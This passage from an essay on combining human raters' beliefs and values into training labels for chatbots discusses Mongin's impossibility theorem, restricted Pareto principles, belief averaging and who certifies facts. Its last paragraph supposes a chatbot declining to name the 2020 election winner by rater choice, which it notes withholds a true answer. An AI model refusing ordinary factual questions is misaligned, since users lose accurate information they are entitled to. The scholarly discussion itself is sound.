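- The group satisfies the same axioms, so it also acts on one set of probabilities and one set of utilities.
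- The group follows the Pareto principle.

If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group can meet both conditions only by adopting one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. Under a stronger Pareto principle, which also lets one person's preference decide when everyone else is indifferent, no ranking meets both conditions.

The conditions conflict in the bypass example. Averaging the raters' overall scores gives the bypass 0.4, which agrees with their unanimous choice, but no belief about the traffic could produce that score when combined with their average values. Giving rater 1 nine tenths of the weight on both beliefs and values would put the bypass slightly ahead, at about 0.08. But the theorem implies that using those weights would contradict the raters' unanimous choice in some other case.

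In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) respond by weakening the Pareto principle. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. To each, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) −5, and not fighting 0. Each is 85% sure of winning, so each expects $0.85-0.75=0.1$ from the duel and prefers to fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim that this agreement is no reason for society to approve the duel, but they don't claim that society must forbid it.

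Their restricted principle applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Further conditions rule out negative weights. The raters disagree about what the bypass would do, so the restricted principle doesn't require the group to approve it. A developer can then pool the raters' beliefs and values separately, as in the last column of the table, but only after recording both.

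Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction, which requires that some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone. Rater 1 wants the bypass only if the chance of more visitors is above two thirds, and rater 2 only if it is below one third, so no shared belief could justify it for both. The test doesn't detect ordinary mistakes, though. The two raters' choice of rest over exercise would pass, because both would choose rest if they shared the false belief that rest works 70% of the time and exercise 50%.

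Averaging beliefs can also give a badly wrong answer when people know different things, as Mongin shows with an example. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw one and put it back without showing the other, and someone asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the number is even only if the other ball was white too. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But they would both say this only if both had drawn white, so the number is certainly even.

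*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) extends this objection to the restricted principle, which can make a group follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after sharing what they know. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that a geometric average of probabilities avoids this problem in a similar example. It also works for the urn. Multiplying the two people's probabilities for each pair of draws leaves only the pair with two white balls, because each person has ruled out every pair in which their own ball was black. It may be simpler to let raters share their evidence before anyone combines their beliefs.

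### Judgements that mix fact and value

Many of the questions raters answer mix fact and value. A rater who calls an answer misleading is judging both what readers will come to believe and how much that matters. Even correctness can involve values. The annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* had trouble agreeing on which answers were correct. Agreement improved when the instructions told them to focus on major errors and omissions, but deciding whether an omission is major requires a judgement about what the reader needs.

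A developer can often divide such questions further. For example, they could split the question of whether advice is harmful into how likely it is to injure someone who follows it and how bad that injury would be compared with the benefit. When a judgement can't sensibly be divided further, they can leave it whole and choose raters with standing to make it. Coyne adds that people exposed to a harm may notice it when outsiders don't. A varied group of raters may therefore be better than a few specialists at finding out what the harms are, even when that is a question of fact.

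Splitting also assumes that people have values to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled view and make one up when asked. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a problem for overall labels too, but unfamiliar hypothetical questions could make it worse. Asking the same question again later would help show which answers are stable.

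### Who certifies the facts

The more serious objection is that whoever supplies the "true" facts can control the labels. In the headache example, $L$ was 20, so an informed rater favours seeing a doctor whenever the chance of a serious cause is above 5%. If an official puts that chance at 6% instead of 2%, the corrected label changes from a 35% chance of "see a doctor" to 55%. The chatbot then learns different advice even though the rater's values haven't changed.

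A company could exercise this power while claiming to follow the public. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility, in which developers say that raters decided but keep most of the control themselves. Procedures that give developers the final word are fairly common. In *Cheems* (2025), which built Chinese reward models, annotators settled disagreements by following guidelines instead of their personal judgement, and the algorithm's developers gave guidance on the hardest cases. That is reasonable under extension, as long as nobody presents the result as the public's view.

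One reply is that somebody's beliefs about the facts always affect the labels. At present those beliefs are the raters' own, and nobody records or checks them. If a developer keeps the original choice, the rater's probabilities and the corrected facts in separate columns, an outsider who disputes the 6% can replace it with 2% and see which labels change. A developer can also mark the labels that change within the range of figures experts consider plausible, and leave them uncorrected.

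Showing raters evidence instead of verdicts limits the certifier's influence, since Jain and colleagues found that evidence alone didn't lead raters to adopt the AI's mistakes. Someone still has to select the evidence, and the selection should be representative, as Dandekar and colleagues ask of recordings of an AI's behaviour. That standard is harder to apply to a disputed question in medicine or economics, where people may disagree about which studies to include.

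These replies are most convincing for facts that outsiders can check, such as recovery rates or product features. For politically charged facts, Coyne separates what is true from what a chatbot should say. Who won the 2020 American presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would let a representative group of raters decide whether a chatbot should name the winner or decline to answer. This gives the public a say without asking it to vote on the election result, but if the group chose refusal, users who asked would not get the true answer.
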